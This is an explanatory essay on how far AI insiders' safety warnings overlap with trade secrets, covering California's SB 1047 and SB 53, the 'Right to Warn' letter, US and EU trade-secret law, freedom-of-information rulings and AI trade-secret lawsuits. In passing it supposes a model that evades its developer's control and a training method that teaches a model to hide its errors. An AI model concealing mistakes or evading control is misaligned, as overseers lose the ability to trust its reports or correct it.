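# How much of an AI safety warning is a trade secret?

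## What is the conflict between safety warnings and trade secrets?

An insider warning is a statement by a current or former worker at an AI company, to anyone outside the usual reporting line, that something at the company is dangerous. The listener can be a regulator, a board member, an outside expert, a journalist or the public. For example, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. By early October Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

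A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is worth money because rivals do not have it. Courts apply a more detailed version of this definition. AI companies argue that insiders who warn of danger may reveal trade secrets, and they have lobbied against laws to protect those insiders for this reason. Supporters of the laws reply that an employee can often describe a danger without revealing how the product works. Which side is closer to right depends on what insiders know, which depends on how a company builds a model and decides to release it.

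### From design to release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Laws such as California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, define which companies qualify. The draft that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed that July covered anyone who had trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training at that scale is slow and expensive. In a letter to California legislators about an earlier bill, SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) mentioned training runs that may last several months. That bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train.

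Engineers first design the neural network's architecture, which is how many layers of calculation it has, how they connect and which parts handle which inputs. They also choose the data mix, meaning which text, code, images and other material the model will learn from, in what proportions and after what filtering. The training recipe covers the rest of the procedure, such as the order of the stages, how strongly the model adjusts after each error and which behaviour earns a reward. During training, software running on thousands of chips adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The finished weights are in effect the product. Someone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it, and Anthropic's letter describes them as an asset that "took enormous time and resources to create".

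Architecture, data mix, training recipe, code and weights make up the technical core, which is what someone would need to build the model. Knowledge of failed experiments is close to that core. A team may spend weeks finding out that a promising method does not work, and a rival who learned this could save that time. Such negative know-how can be a trade secret too.

Evaluations come next, though some run during training. They test what the model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it gives expert help with a biological weapon or evades its developer's control. The questions, the scoring and the methods for drawing out hidden abilities are technical knowledge. Governance facts are about how the company decides and behaves. They include whether it ran the test, how many days the testers had, whether their schedule was shortened, and what managers did about the result, as well as whether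 the company overruled its safety team or broke a promise.

It is harder to tell whether the test result itself is a trade secret. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues argue in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (2025) that a safety process could count as a trade secret if it gives the company an edge, but that a finding of substantial risk may not. That seems right for a bare finding that the model failed, but it is less clear for a full score sheet, from which a competitor could learn the strengths of an unreleased model.

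Companies publish safety frameworks that set out in advance how they will respond to such results. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Under each, the company tests every new generation of models for the ability to cause a catastrophe, and tightens its safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. The frameworks are public, but whether a company followed its own is a governance fact that sometimes only employees know.

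Some companies also have an internal safety committee to review the evidence. OpenAI told the news site Axios for *OpenAI insiders' call* that board members and company safety leaders head its committee. Such a committee's discussions are mostly about governance, including who objected and what the executives answered. Finally, executives make the release decision, weighing the test results against cost, schedule and competitors' upcoming launches. To let outsiders see some of this step, the July 2025 draft of SB 53 required a developer whose release would pose a catastrophic risk to publish its reasoning, its decision process and the limitations of its tests.

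The early steps therefore produce technical knowledge, the late ones produce mostly governance facts, and evaluations produce both. This division is imperfect. A launch date, for example, is a fact about a decision, but a rival would benefit from learning it early. Similarly, a valuable new training method might make a model more capable but also make its written reasoning a poor guide to what it is doing, which is dangerous. A fact like this, which matters for safety and would also help a rival, is an overlap case.

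### Three reasons for silence

A company may tell an employee to keep information confidential because it has commercial value, because the employee promised to, or because someone could use it to cause harm. People usually call the information "sensitive" in all three cases, which adds to the problem because the word doesn't show which reason applies.

Trade secret law protects the commercial value of information. A company loses that value when a competitor uses the information, so it matters a great deal who receives it. The company loses little if a regulator reads its training recipe and keeps it confidential.

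Contracts can restrict much more than trade secret law does. Employees sign agreements about confidential information, meaning anything a contract or company policy forbids them to disclose. That is a far wider class than trade secrets, and in principle it could include trivial information. Some agreements do not concern secrets at all. A lifelong promise not to disparage a company, for example, would stop a former employee from repeating criticism already published in a newspaper. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign such a promise, with nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

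Dangerous detail is information that could help someone do harm, whether or not it has commercial value. Examples include the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards, or the steps of a lethal laboratory procedure that a model wrote out during a test. Misuse of such detail is a greater worry than a rival company learning it, so the person giving the warning has as much reason as the employer to leave it out.

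The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 treated trade secrets and dangerous details as separate grounds for redaction. It let companies black out parts of a safety document before publishing it where this was necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It did not list a company's own claim that something is confidential as a ground.

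On 1 October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had parted ways with three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". An unnamed source told Bloomberg that the three had given company details to an outside group that tests AI models, and that some of these details concerned how OpenAI's systems are built (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). If the source is right, the employees shared some of the company's core technical information.

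The three researchers deny wrongdoing. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) describes their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, which says that one of them, Mikita Balesni, took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni also says OpenAI told him it had lost trust in him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026), whose three writers side with the researchers. That complaint is more about whom he talked to than about any particular fact he shared. Neither side has published anything that shows whether the information had commercial value, or whether sharing it broke a rule or could have hurt anyone. The researchers believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs, so it is not clear that what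 they shared was a warning.

### What each side asked for

The insiders' best-known statement is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six of them did so anonymously. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. They also said that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

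"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" calls on companies, in the third of its four principles, to let employees raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". This condition is a substantial concession to the companies because it accepts that trade secrets can limit what employees disclose.

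The fourth principle goes further. Under it, companies would not retaliate against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. The signatories accepted that nobody should release such information unnecessarily, but they did not repeat the trade-secret proviso. The text supports two readings of this omission. They may have thought the proviso was implied, because trade secrets are a kind of confidential information, or they may have wanted to leave room for an overlap case, where a warning makes no sense without the secret.

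In reply, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its safety committee and an anonymous "integrity hotline", Axios reported. But the signatories had complained that they could speak only to the company.

SB 1047, a California bill, would have protected employees who warned about the risks of their companies' AI models. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supported it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic agreed that whistleblower protections "make sense" but called the bill's language too broad. The company wrote that this could lead to spurious whistleblowing that leaks intellectual property or disrupts companies for reasons with little connection to catastrophic risk, but it gave no example of such a leak.

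As a remedy, Anthropic asked legislators to limit the protection to reports that a company had made false statements about its safety framework or had failed to follow it, and to exclude contractors and subcontractors. Such reports concern governance, so they are the kind least likely to contain a trade secret. Under this proposal, an employee who reported a danger that the framework didn't mention would not be protected.

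Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and the argument returned the next year with SB 53, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that AI companies pressed Wiener's team about insiders who might reveal proprietary information, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill. Gandhi took the worry seriously himself. In the final weeks, legislators narrowed the protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Wiener's office would not say who had asked for the changes, so the link between the lobbying and the narrower protection is plausible but undocumented.

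The Information, a technology news site, reports that several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have fought bills to protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might get out. But the same article describes new whistleblowing policies at both companies. A later bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, while several trade groups still opposed the bill or wanted amendments.

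Wilson and colleagues think the fear of leaks may be overblown. They found few examples of whistleblowers revealing trade secrets in ways that harmed a company, and they point out that an employee who needs a secret as proof can show it only to the authorities. They write for groups that support whistleblowers or campaign for AI safety laws. The rarity of leaks is also hard to interpret, because people under strict agreements have good reason to keep quiet about technical matters. Still, they offer more evidence than Anthropic's letter did for the opposite view.

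### What would be left?

The two sides disagree about how much of an ordinary safety warning is proprietary, though neither wants every secret published or every warning suppressed. A direct way to examine the question is to remove from a warning everything a rival could use and see what is left.

Suppose an employee reports that a company promised six weeks of testing and allowed one, that it overrode its own safety team, and that it trained the model by a new method which taught the model to hide its errors. If the employee leaves out the method, the complaints about testing and the safety team remain intact, and they contain nothing that would help a competitor build a better model. But the remaining complaint would be only that the model hides its errors, which might alarm a reader but would give an expert very little to check.

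It is hard to tell from real warnings whether a safety warning needs to reveal trade secrets, because an author who reveals none may not have needed them or may have had to leave out the part that mattered. When the 2024 letter appeared, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the allegations thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. That complaint is about governance and reveals no technology. But Platformer also noted that the allegations may have been thin because the employees had signed agreements that forbade them to say more.

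## When is a fact about an AI company a trade secret in law?

The US federal definition of a trade secret is in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Congress adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2016 through the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which also gave owners a right to sue in federal court. The states have their own trade secret laws, and most follow a model text, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose definition is very similar to the federal one.

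The federal definition of a trade secret has three elements. The fact must be a type of information that the statute covers, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It must also have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from disclosing or using it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A contract may still forbid an employee to repeat a fact that does not meet this definition.

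If a fact meets all three, an employee who learned it under a duty to keep it secret commits misappropriation by disclosing it without the owner's consent. An employee who posted a training recipe online would therefore be liable even if no competitor ever read it. A separate immunity covers some confidential reports to officials, so the definition matters most for warnings to the press, the public or outside experts.

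Suppose an insider knows the training recipe for a new model. The insider also knows that the company did not run an evaluation its own safety framework required, and that executives overruled the safety team's objection to the release. The company would probably like to keep all three facts quiet, but the law may treat them differently.

### Type and secrecy

The type element excludes very little. The statute covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", and its examples include methods, techniques, processes and codes. A training recipe fits easily. The other two facts would probably satisfy this element too. They are less like the statute's examples, since a test that nobody ran is hardly a method, but the list is not exhaustive, and a decision about when to release a product is business information in the ordinary sense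 of the words.

Secrecy depends on what the company did to protect the information. *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) shows that courts often accept confidentiality agreements and limits on access as reasonable measures. A frontier developer is likely to have both for its training recipes. The same agreements usually cover what employees hear in meetings, so the company can claim that it also protected information about a skipped test or an overruled objection. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, allows for trade secrets that an employee has memorised without taking any documents.

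An outsider can sometimes work out a governance fact without a leak. If a company's framework requires a test, and its published safety report for a new model gives no result for that test, a careful reader may conclude that the company didn't run it. The omission would then be readily ascertainable, so the claim to secrecy would be weak. Published documents usually contain no sign of an overruled objection. Only a few people may know of it, so it could be a better-kept secret than the recipe, parts of which a rival might guess from published research.

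### Value to a rival

The training recipe and the governance facts differ sharply on the third element. A rival that had the recipe could train a comparable model for less money. Knowing that a competitor skipped a test or ignored its safety team would not help a rival train a model. Disclosing those facts would hurt the company because customers, investors and officials would think less of it. On this argument, governance facts are merely embarrassing, and trade secret law protects a company's competitive advantage, not its reputation.

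The wording of the statute gives the argument some support. Before 2016, the information's value had to come from "the public" not knowing it. A company could gain a great deal by hiding a skipped test from the public, so the old wording arguably covered that fact. Congress then replaced "the public" with a narrower test. The information must now be unknown to another person who could profit by disclosing or using it, so a court has to ask who that person is and how they would profit.

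The highest authority for the distinction is a footnote by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given the Environmental Protection Agency health, safety and environmental data about its products. It objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and use them when considering other companies' applications. The Court held that this could be a taking of Monsanto's property, for which the government might have to pay compensation. But it limited which losses would count. If a competitor used the data to register its own product more easily or to improve its technology, Monsanto would lose the advantage that made the secret valuable. If the data showed that a pesticide had harmful side effects and sales fell, the product would have become worth less to consumers, and the Court wrote that such a loss "cannot constitute the taking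 of a trade secret".

The reasoning applies well to AI developers. Customers who leave a developer because it skipped a safety test do so because they think less of the product, and competitors gain no knowledge they can use. However, the case was about what the government owes a company whose data it uses, and the justices did not have to decide what an employee may disclose. They also accepted that health and safety data can be trade secrets under state law. The footnote excludes only the loss that comes from customers' reaction to such data.

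The legal scholar Camilla Hrdy has developed the point into a general test. She argues that the statute requires economic value that comes from secrecy, so a court should not presume that value exists just because a company kept something secret. A claim can fail on the amount, causation, type or timing of the value. In her view, only value in a competitive market should count, which excludes reputational value. The bare fact of the skipped test would then fail on type. A secret launch date might pass until launch day and fail on timing afterwards.

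European law leaves the question more open. Article 2 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also requires that the information be secret, that it have "commercial value because it is secret", and that the person who lawfully controls it have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The provision follows TRIPS, an international trade agreement, and Hrdy (2023) notes in *Independent Economic Value* that Chinese law also refers to commercial value. Unlike the American statute, Article 2 does not specify who must be able to profit from the information. A European company could argue that a skipped test has commercial value as a secret because customers who don't know about it keep buying.

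The European secrecy requirement is a little less helpful to companies. Under the Directive, information is not secret if it is generally known or readily accessible among people "within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information in question". If researchers at several AI companies know that one developer routinely skips a test, that fact may no longer be secret, even if the public has never heard of it. The Directive's scope is otherwise broad, and its preamble mentions business plans, information on customers and suppliers, and market research and strategies.

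### Embarrassment under the Freedom of Information Act

American judges have distinguished embarrassment from competitive harm mainly in disputes over government records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request documents from a federal agency. Its Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets, as well as confidential commercial or financial information that came from someone outside the government.

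In 1979 a consumer group asked the Food and Drug Administration for records about intraocular lenses, which surgeons implant after removing a cataract. The records included several thousand reports of adverse reactions, and the agency withheld many of them as trade secrets. It relied on an old, broad definition that covered any compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. Almost all unpublished safety data would qualify. Writing for the appeals court in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*, Judge Harry Edwards (1983) adopted a narrower definition for deciding which records are exempt from release. Under it, a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. The lens records were not trade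 secrets because they had at most a "tangential" connection with making lenses.

A training recipe would meet that definition, but a skipped evaluation or an overruled objection would not. The Justice Department called the decision that adopted this definition a "sharp departure" from the almost universal view among courts that trade secrets extend to pricing and customer lists.

The consumer group still failed to get most of the documents, because they also counted as confidential commercial information, which at the time required a likelihood of substantial competitive harm. The manufacturers had shown that rivals would get the results of expensive research and testing for free. In a footnote, Edwards adopted a law review article's view that only harm from competitors' "affirmative use of proprietary information" should count, and not injury from disgruntled customers or employees or from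 embarrassing publicity about violations of safety laws.

That footnote comes very close to the case of an AI company that skipped a required test. The decision as a whole also shows why a completed test is harder to classify than a skipped one. Safety testing can cost a great deal, and a rival can sometimes reuse the results. In *Chevron Chemical Co. v. Costle* (1978), a pesticide company had spent more than $1 million on test data that it gave to federal agencies and tried to keep from competitors. A full set of evaluation results for an AI model might have a similar value, but a skipped evaluation produces no results for a rival to use.

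The Supreme Court removed much of the footnote's force in 2019. A newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the government how much individual grocery stores took in from food stamps. According to the Justice Department's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Court held that commercial information is "confidential" at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explains in *Supreme Court Invalidates the Requirement to Show Substantial Competitive Harm* (2019) that lower courts had required proof of competitive harm for decades, but the justices found no basis for this in the statute. If an AI company privately tells a federal agency that it skipped a test, and the agency has promised confidentiality, the company no longer has to show that a rival could use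 the fact.

A company must still show that the fact is commercial, and judges have kept part of the older distinction on this point. Buccafusco and his co-authors cite a 2023 appeals court ruling about the companies that supplied a drug for federal executions. The court held that the risk of public scrutiny did not by itself make the companies' names commercial information. In 2021 a New York federal court similarly refused to treat customers' complaints about the vaping company Juul as commercial just because they related to commerce. In 2020 a California court did not protect a retailer's figures on workplace injuries, because the retailer had not kept them private in practice.

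The freedom-of-information cases do not settle whether an employee who reveals a governance fact has disclosed a trade secret, because they decide which records an agency may withhold. In *Argus Leader* the justices interpreted the word "confidential", which is a separate ground from "trade secrets" in the same exemption. Edwards limited his definition to Exemption 4 and expressly took no view on other areas of law. He rejected the broad definition partly because it was designed to protect businesses from breaches of confidence by departing employees and others, and so did not suit public records. That reasoning could hurt whistleblowers, because a company suing a former employee could argue that the broad definition is the right one for its case.

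The two fields may also influence each other. Varadarajan (2021) argues that *Argus Leader* is part of a wider expansion of trade secrecy, in which courts abandon strict limits on what can be a business secret and look instead at how a firm treats its information. If she is right, a company could strengthen its claim to almost any fact by guarding it more closely.

### Arguments for the companies

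The definition refers to people who can obtain economic value from the "disclosure or use" of information, and a company could base an argument on the word "disclosure". A rival's sales staff could win customers by telling them that the company skipped its safety tests, and an investor who had bet against its shares could profit from publishing the fact. Read literally, the definition includes both. But this reading would turn nearly every damaging fact about a company into a trade secret, including evidence of fraud, and it is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's reasoning about pesticides. Most courts would probably resist it, though the text does not plainly rule it out.

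Buccafusco and colleagues raise a more general doubt. They write that "economic" value, in the economists' sense, would cover anything that helps a business, including keeping embarrassing or even fraudulent information from the public. They recognise that Hrdy's narrower reading might do some good, but expect the line between reputational and commercial harm to be hard to draw and easy to manipulate. The same information can be useful to a rival, damaging to a reputation, or both. Often nobody can tell which without seeing it, and once the public has seen it, it is no longer secret.

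Their best examples are technical. An algorithm may be both discriminatory and valuable, and a court can't decide whether it is discriminatory without examining it closely. The problem is less severe for the two governance facts, because a judge can understand "the company did not run the test" without seeing anything else. It is more severe for a statement such as "the new training method makes the model hide its errors", where the same few words may reveal both the danger and the commercially valuable information.

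Companies may also benefit from the way courts apply the value element. Some judges infer value from secrecy, reasoning that a firm would not pay to protect worthless information. By that logic, a company that went to great trouble to conceal a skipped test would have shown that the fact was valuable. Dickinson, in *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value*, complains that courts accept development costs or continued use as proof of value and overlook competition. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction could add to the confusion, because it mentions the person who could profit from the information under the heading of secrecy and treats whether the information derives value "from being secret" as a separate question. A juror who considered that second question alone might well think that avoiding a scandal was valuable.

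Hrdy and Dickinson both want courts to take the economics more seriously, which implies that many courts do not. Their work is therefore better evidence of what the statute ought to mean than of how a particular judge would rule. In *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion*, Graves and Katyal (2021) similarly argue that some less traditional claims involve information that is not a trade secret. Companies bring such claims anyway, and an employee who faces one may have to pay a lawyer to fight it.

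### Failed experiments and compilations

Negative know-how, meaning knowledge of methods that failed, is a stronger ground for companies because a rival can use it. The federal definition requires only "actual or potential" value and does not require the owner to use the information, so negative know-how can qualify. Hrdy includes it, along with early-stage research, among the sources of economic value.

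The effect differs across the three facts. A rival that learns the company did not run the evaluation learns nothing about what works, because the company tried nothing. A lawyer might reply that a successful launch without the test shows that the test is unnecessary, and that knowing this could save a competitor some weeks. That argument seems weak, because the competitor already knows it could release a model without testing it, and one launch without an accident is poor evidence that testing is unnecessary.

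The overruled objection needs more care because an objection usually comes with reasons. Suppose the safety team opposed the release because a new way of rewarding the model during training had taught it to conceal mistakes, and two attempted repairs had failed. The failed repairs are negative know-how that would be useful to a rival considering the same reward method. An employee could leave out the repairs and report that the team objected and executives overruled it, but a journalist would naturally ask why the team objected.

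A compilation can be a trade secret even if each item in it would be harmless alone. The American statute lists compilations among its examples, and the Directive also protects information that is not generally known "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". An employee who supplies more evidence for a governance complaint therefore strengthens the company's argument that the complaint reveals a trade secret. One sentence about a skipped test reveals little, but a twenty-page chronology of every test, with its date, staffing, cost and score, might let a competitor reconstruct how the company develops its models and when the next one is due.

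To claim the compilation as a trade secret, the company would have to show that secrecy made it valuable to someone who could profit from it. One embarrassing sentence would not become a trade secret just because it also appeared in a valuable file.

### Diversity figures as trade secrets

Companies have tried to protect facts as trade secrets that are neither technical nor obviously useful to a rival. The best-documented example is the number of women and members of racial minorities whom technology companies employ. *Diversity as a Trade Secret* (Williams, 2019) traces the argument that these numbers are trade secrets, first in requests to the government and then in the courts.

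In 2011 the broadcaster CNN asked twenty technology companies for their workforce diversity figures, and only three supplied them. CNN then turned to the federal government, which collects such data from large employers. Apple, Google, Hewlett-Packard, IBM and Microsoft objected that release would cause them competitive harm, and the Labor Department provided data for only five of the twenty companies. When Reveal, an investigative news organisation, sought similar data in 2018, seven companies claimed that their diversity statistics were trade secrets, and all but one of them also claimed that the letters in which they said so were trade secrets. Reveal sued that April, and in October the department agreed to release five companies' figures despite the companies' objections.

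Oracle and Palantir argued that their diversity figures would give competitors a "road map" for poaching their staff, according to BloombergQuint's *Silicon Valley Is Using Trade Secrets to Hide Its Race Problem*. IBM went further in 2018 and sued to stop its former chief diversity officer from taking a similar job at Microsoft, alleging that she knew diversity data and strategies that were trade secrets.

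In *Moussouris v. Microsoft*, a sex discrimination case, Microsoft asked the court to seal documents about its diversity programmes, on which it said it spent tens of millions of dollars. It argued that competitors could copy its strategies and try to recruit its staff, and that outsiders might misinterpret the figures. A special master, an official the court had appointed to examine such questions, recommended sealing the strategies because competitors could use them, but declined to treat the raw figures as trade secrets because they could harm only Microsoft's reputation. The judge adopted the recommendation in full in March 2018.

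As Williams describes it, the ruling is perhaps the closest parallel to a case about an AI company's governance facts. "The company did not run the evaluation" resembles the raw figures, since it is a plain fact about conduct that makes the company look bad. The company's plan for which tests to run, in what order and with what staff, resembles the strategies. But the ruling decided only what should stay out of the public court file, not whether someone who revealed the figures would be liable for misappropriation, and another federal court need not follow it.

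The dispute over diversity data continued after *Argus Leader*. In December 2023 the Labor Department told a federal court that companies wanted to withhold the same kind of data to protect, among other things, their "staffing strategies". An AI company could make a similar argument about the overruled objection. Safety researchers are scarce, and a competitor that learned of a demoralised safety team might try to hire its members. The argument is not absurd, but it would apply equally to any news of unhappy employees, and the special master had already heard Microsoft's version of it and refused to protect the raw figures.

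None of these rulings concerned an AI evaluation. A little-noticed case may have dealt with a skipped evaluation, but the closest guidance comes from disputes over eye lenses, pesticides and hiring. Those disputes suggest that a company would have a weak claim under the value element if it sued only over the statement that an evaluation was skipped. Its lawyers would probably look through everything else the employee had disclosed for a test method, a failed repair or a release schedule, and sue over that instead.

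## What could a rival use?

A rival benefits from another AI company's secret if it saves the rival money or time, or lets the rival act before the owner does. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had left the company, says that an advanced model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to develop, and that xAI's Grok 4 took billions of dollars of investment. But a single fact would rarely save a rival the whole cost of a model. The saving depends on the fact and on which chips, data and staff the rival already has.

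### Savings from the technical core

A copy of the finished weights would save a rival the most. The rival could run the model or train it further for its own purposes, paying only for chips and software. Selling it openly might be risky, since the owner could recognise its answers. An insider would have to copy an enormous file to leak the weights, which can't be done in a conversation or a letter, and it is hard to think of a warning that would need that file.

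Training code keeps thousands of chips working together, and a rival who copied it might save months of engineering. Inference code runs the finished model for customers, so better inference code makes each answer cheaper to produce. A rival with different hardware would have to rewrite much of either. An insider can describe in a sentence what a piece of code does, but that description is usually worth much less to a rival than the code.

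The training recipe is easier to give away, and one sentence about it can be worth millions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company plans a $100 million final training run and first tries twenty versions of the recipe in small runs costing $1 million each. A rival who learned which version won could check it for $1 million instead of spending $20 million on the search. If that version also reached the same performance with a fifth less computation, the rival would also save $20 million on a final run of the same size. Even a list of ten failed versions, a form of negative know-how, would spare the rival $10 million of experiments.

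How much a rival gains from learning about a model's architecture depends on the detail. Researchers already publish many designs, so a rival may learn little from hearing that a model sends different inputs to different parts of the network. Knowing the number and size of those parts, or the adjustment that stopped a large training run from failing, could save it several expensive attempts, though it would still have to pay for its own training run.

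A rival that knows the data mix can also run fewer experiments, because developers otherwise have to find out how much code, mathematics or conversation to include and what to filter out. It can use a list of sources to identify which publishers to approach for a licence. It may be unable to get some of the data, such as the owner's records of how customers use its products.

Chip and cluster designs are useful mainly to companies that can afford to build with them. A cluster is a large group of chips that work as one computer, and its performance depends on the chips, the connections between them and the scheduling software. A rival with its own chip designers might use the designs quickly, but a small start-up would still need a manufacturer, a data centre and a lot of money.

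### Secrets that companies have named in court

A detailed public list of AI secrets comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied internal documents while he was setting up an AI company in China. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of secrets. Three cover the main components of Google's own AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), the machines and systems built around those chips, and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines and software that Google designed for graphics processing units, AI chips that it buys from another company. The last two cover a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and the card's software. No category includes a model's weights, data mix or training recipe, or a governance fact.

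Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Larger competitors could have used them too. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on the chip maker Nvidia.

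Ding's lawyers replied that much of the technology was already in Google's published patents, and that its value came from the billions Google had spent on infrastructure. They also told the jury that one of the files marked "Confidential" was a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The infrastructure argument is somewhat persuasive if the rival is a start-up, but much less so if it is Amazon or Microsoft, which design their own chips.

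The indictment described the secrets only by category, but prosecutors had identified 105 specific documents by the time of the trial. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft counts stood. Ding received a prison sentence of one day less than a year, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Restitution repays a victim's losses, so this amount doesn't measure what a competitor would have saved. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

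xAI made a much broader claim in its August 2025 case against Li, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It wrote that trade secrets protect "nearly all" of its developments, and listed model weights, training data, tuning methods, system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything), know-how "and more". It was vaguer about what Li had taken, which it called "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT". These could save competitors billions of dollars in research and years of work, xAI claimed. A company suing a former employee has every reason to choose a high figure, so this one is weak evidence of what the files were worth.

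xAI still won a temporary restraining order within days. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Judge Rita Lin modified and signed on 2 September, contains no list of secrets. It barred Li from using or disclosing "Confidential Information" as his employment agreement defined it. That definition included any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. The order also kept Li from working on generative AI for a competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. It was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court extended it.

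Such a loose description could work partly because the dispute was about files. According to xAI, Li had admitted in writing, with his lawyer present, that he took them. Investigators could search his devices and delete what they found. An employee who has only talked to someone has no files to delete, and would learn little from such an order about what they may say next.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets. Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes the lawsuit's references to source code, business plans and "operational advantages in launching data centers". *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, adds inference code that a second engineer allegedly copied and data-centre information that a finance executive allegedly took. The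 alleged secrets are not all technical, since a plan for opening data centres is largely business information.

OpenAI denied the accusations, including the claim that Li had revealed secrets in a job interview presentation. OpenAI said the presentation never took place. In its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025), OpenAI also objected that xAI had not identified the secrets in the presentation or explained how OpenAI should have recognised them.

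Judge Lin, who also heard this case, dismissed it in February 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced a theft or misused anything, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She dismissed the revised complaint on 15 June and did not allow another. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking new employees about their past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets. Because the rulings were about OpenAI's conduct, they give little guidance on how precisely xAI would have had to describe its secrets, or whether its data-centre plans would have qualified as trade secrets.

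Outsiders can rarely tell whether a rival has used a leaked secret, so the value of a leak is hard to measure. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a 2019 dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. The court could not compare their code directly at that stage, so it relied on an expert's opinion that independent development would have been impossible.

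xAI had to be more specific when it challenged a California law, AB 2013. The law requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post documentation about their training data, as Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, explain. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and asked the court to suspend enforcement while the case continued. The court refused in March 2026. It criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

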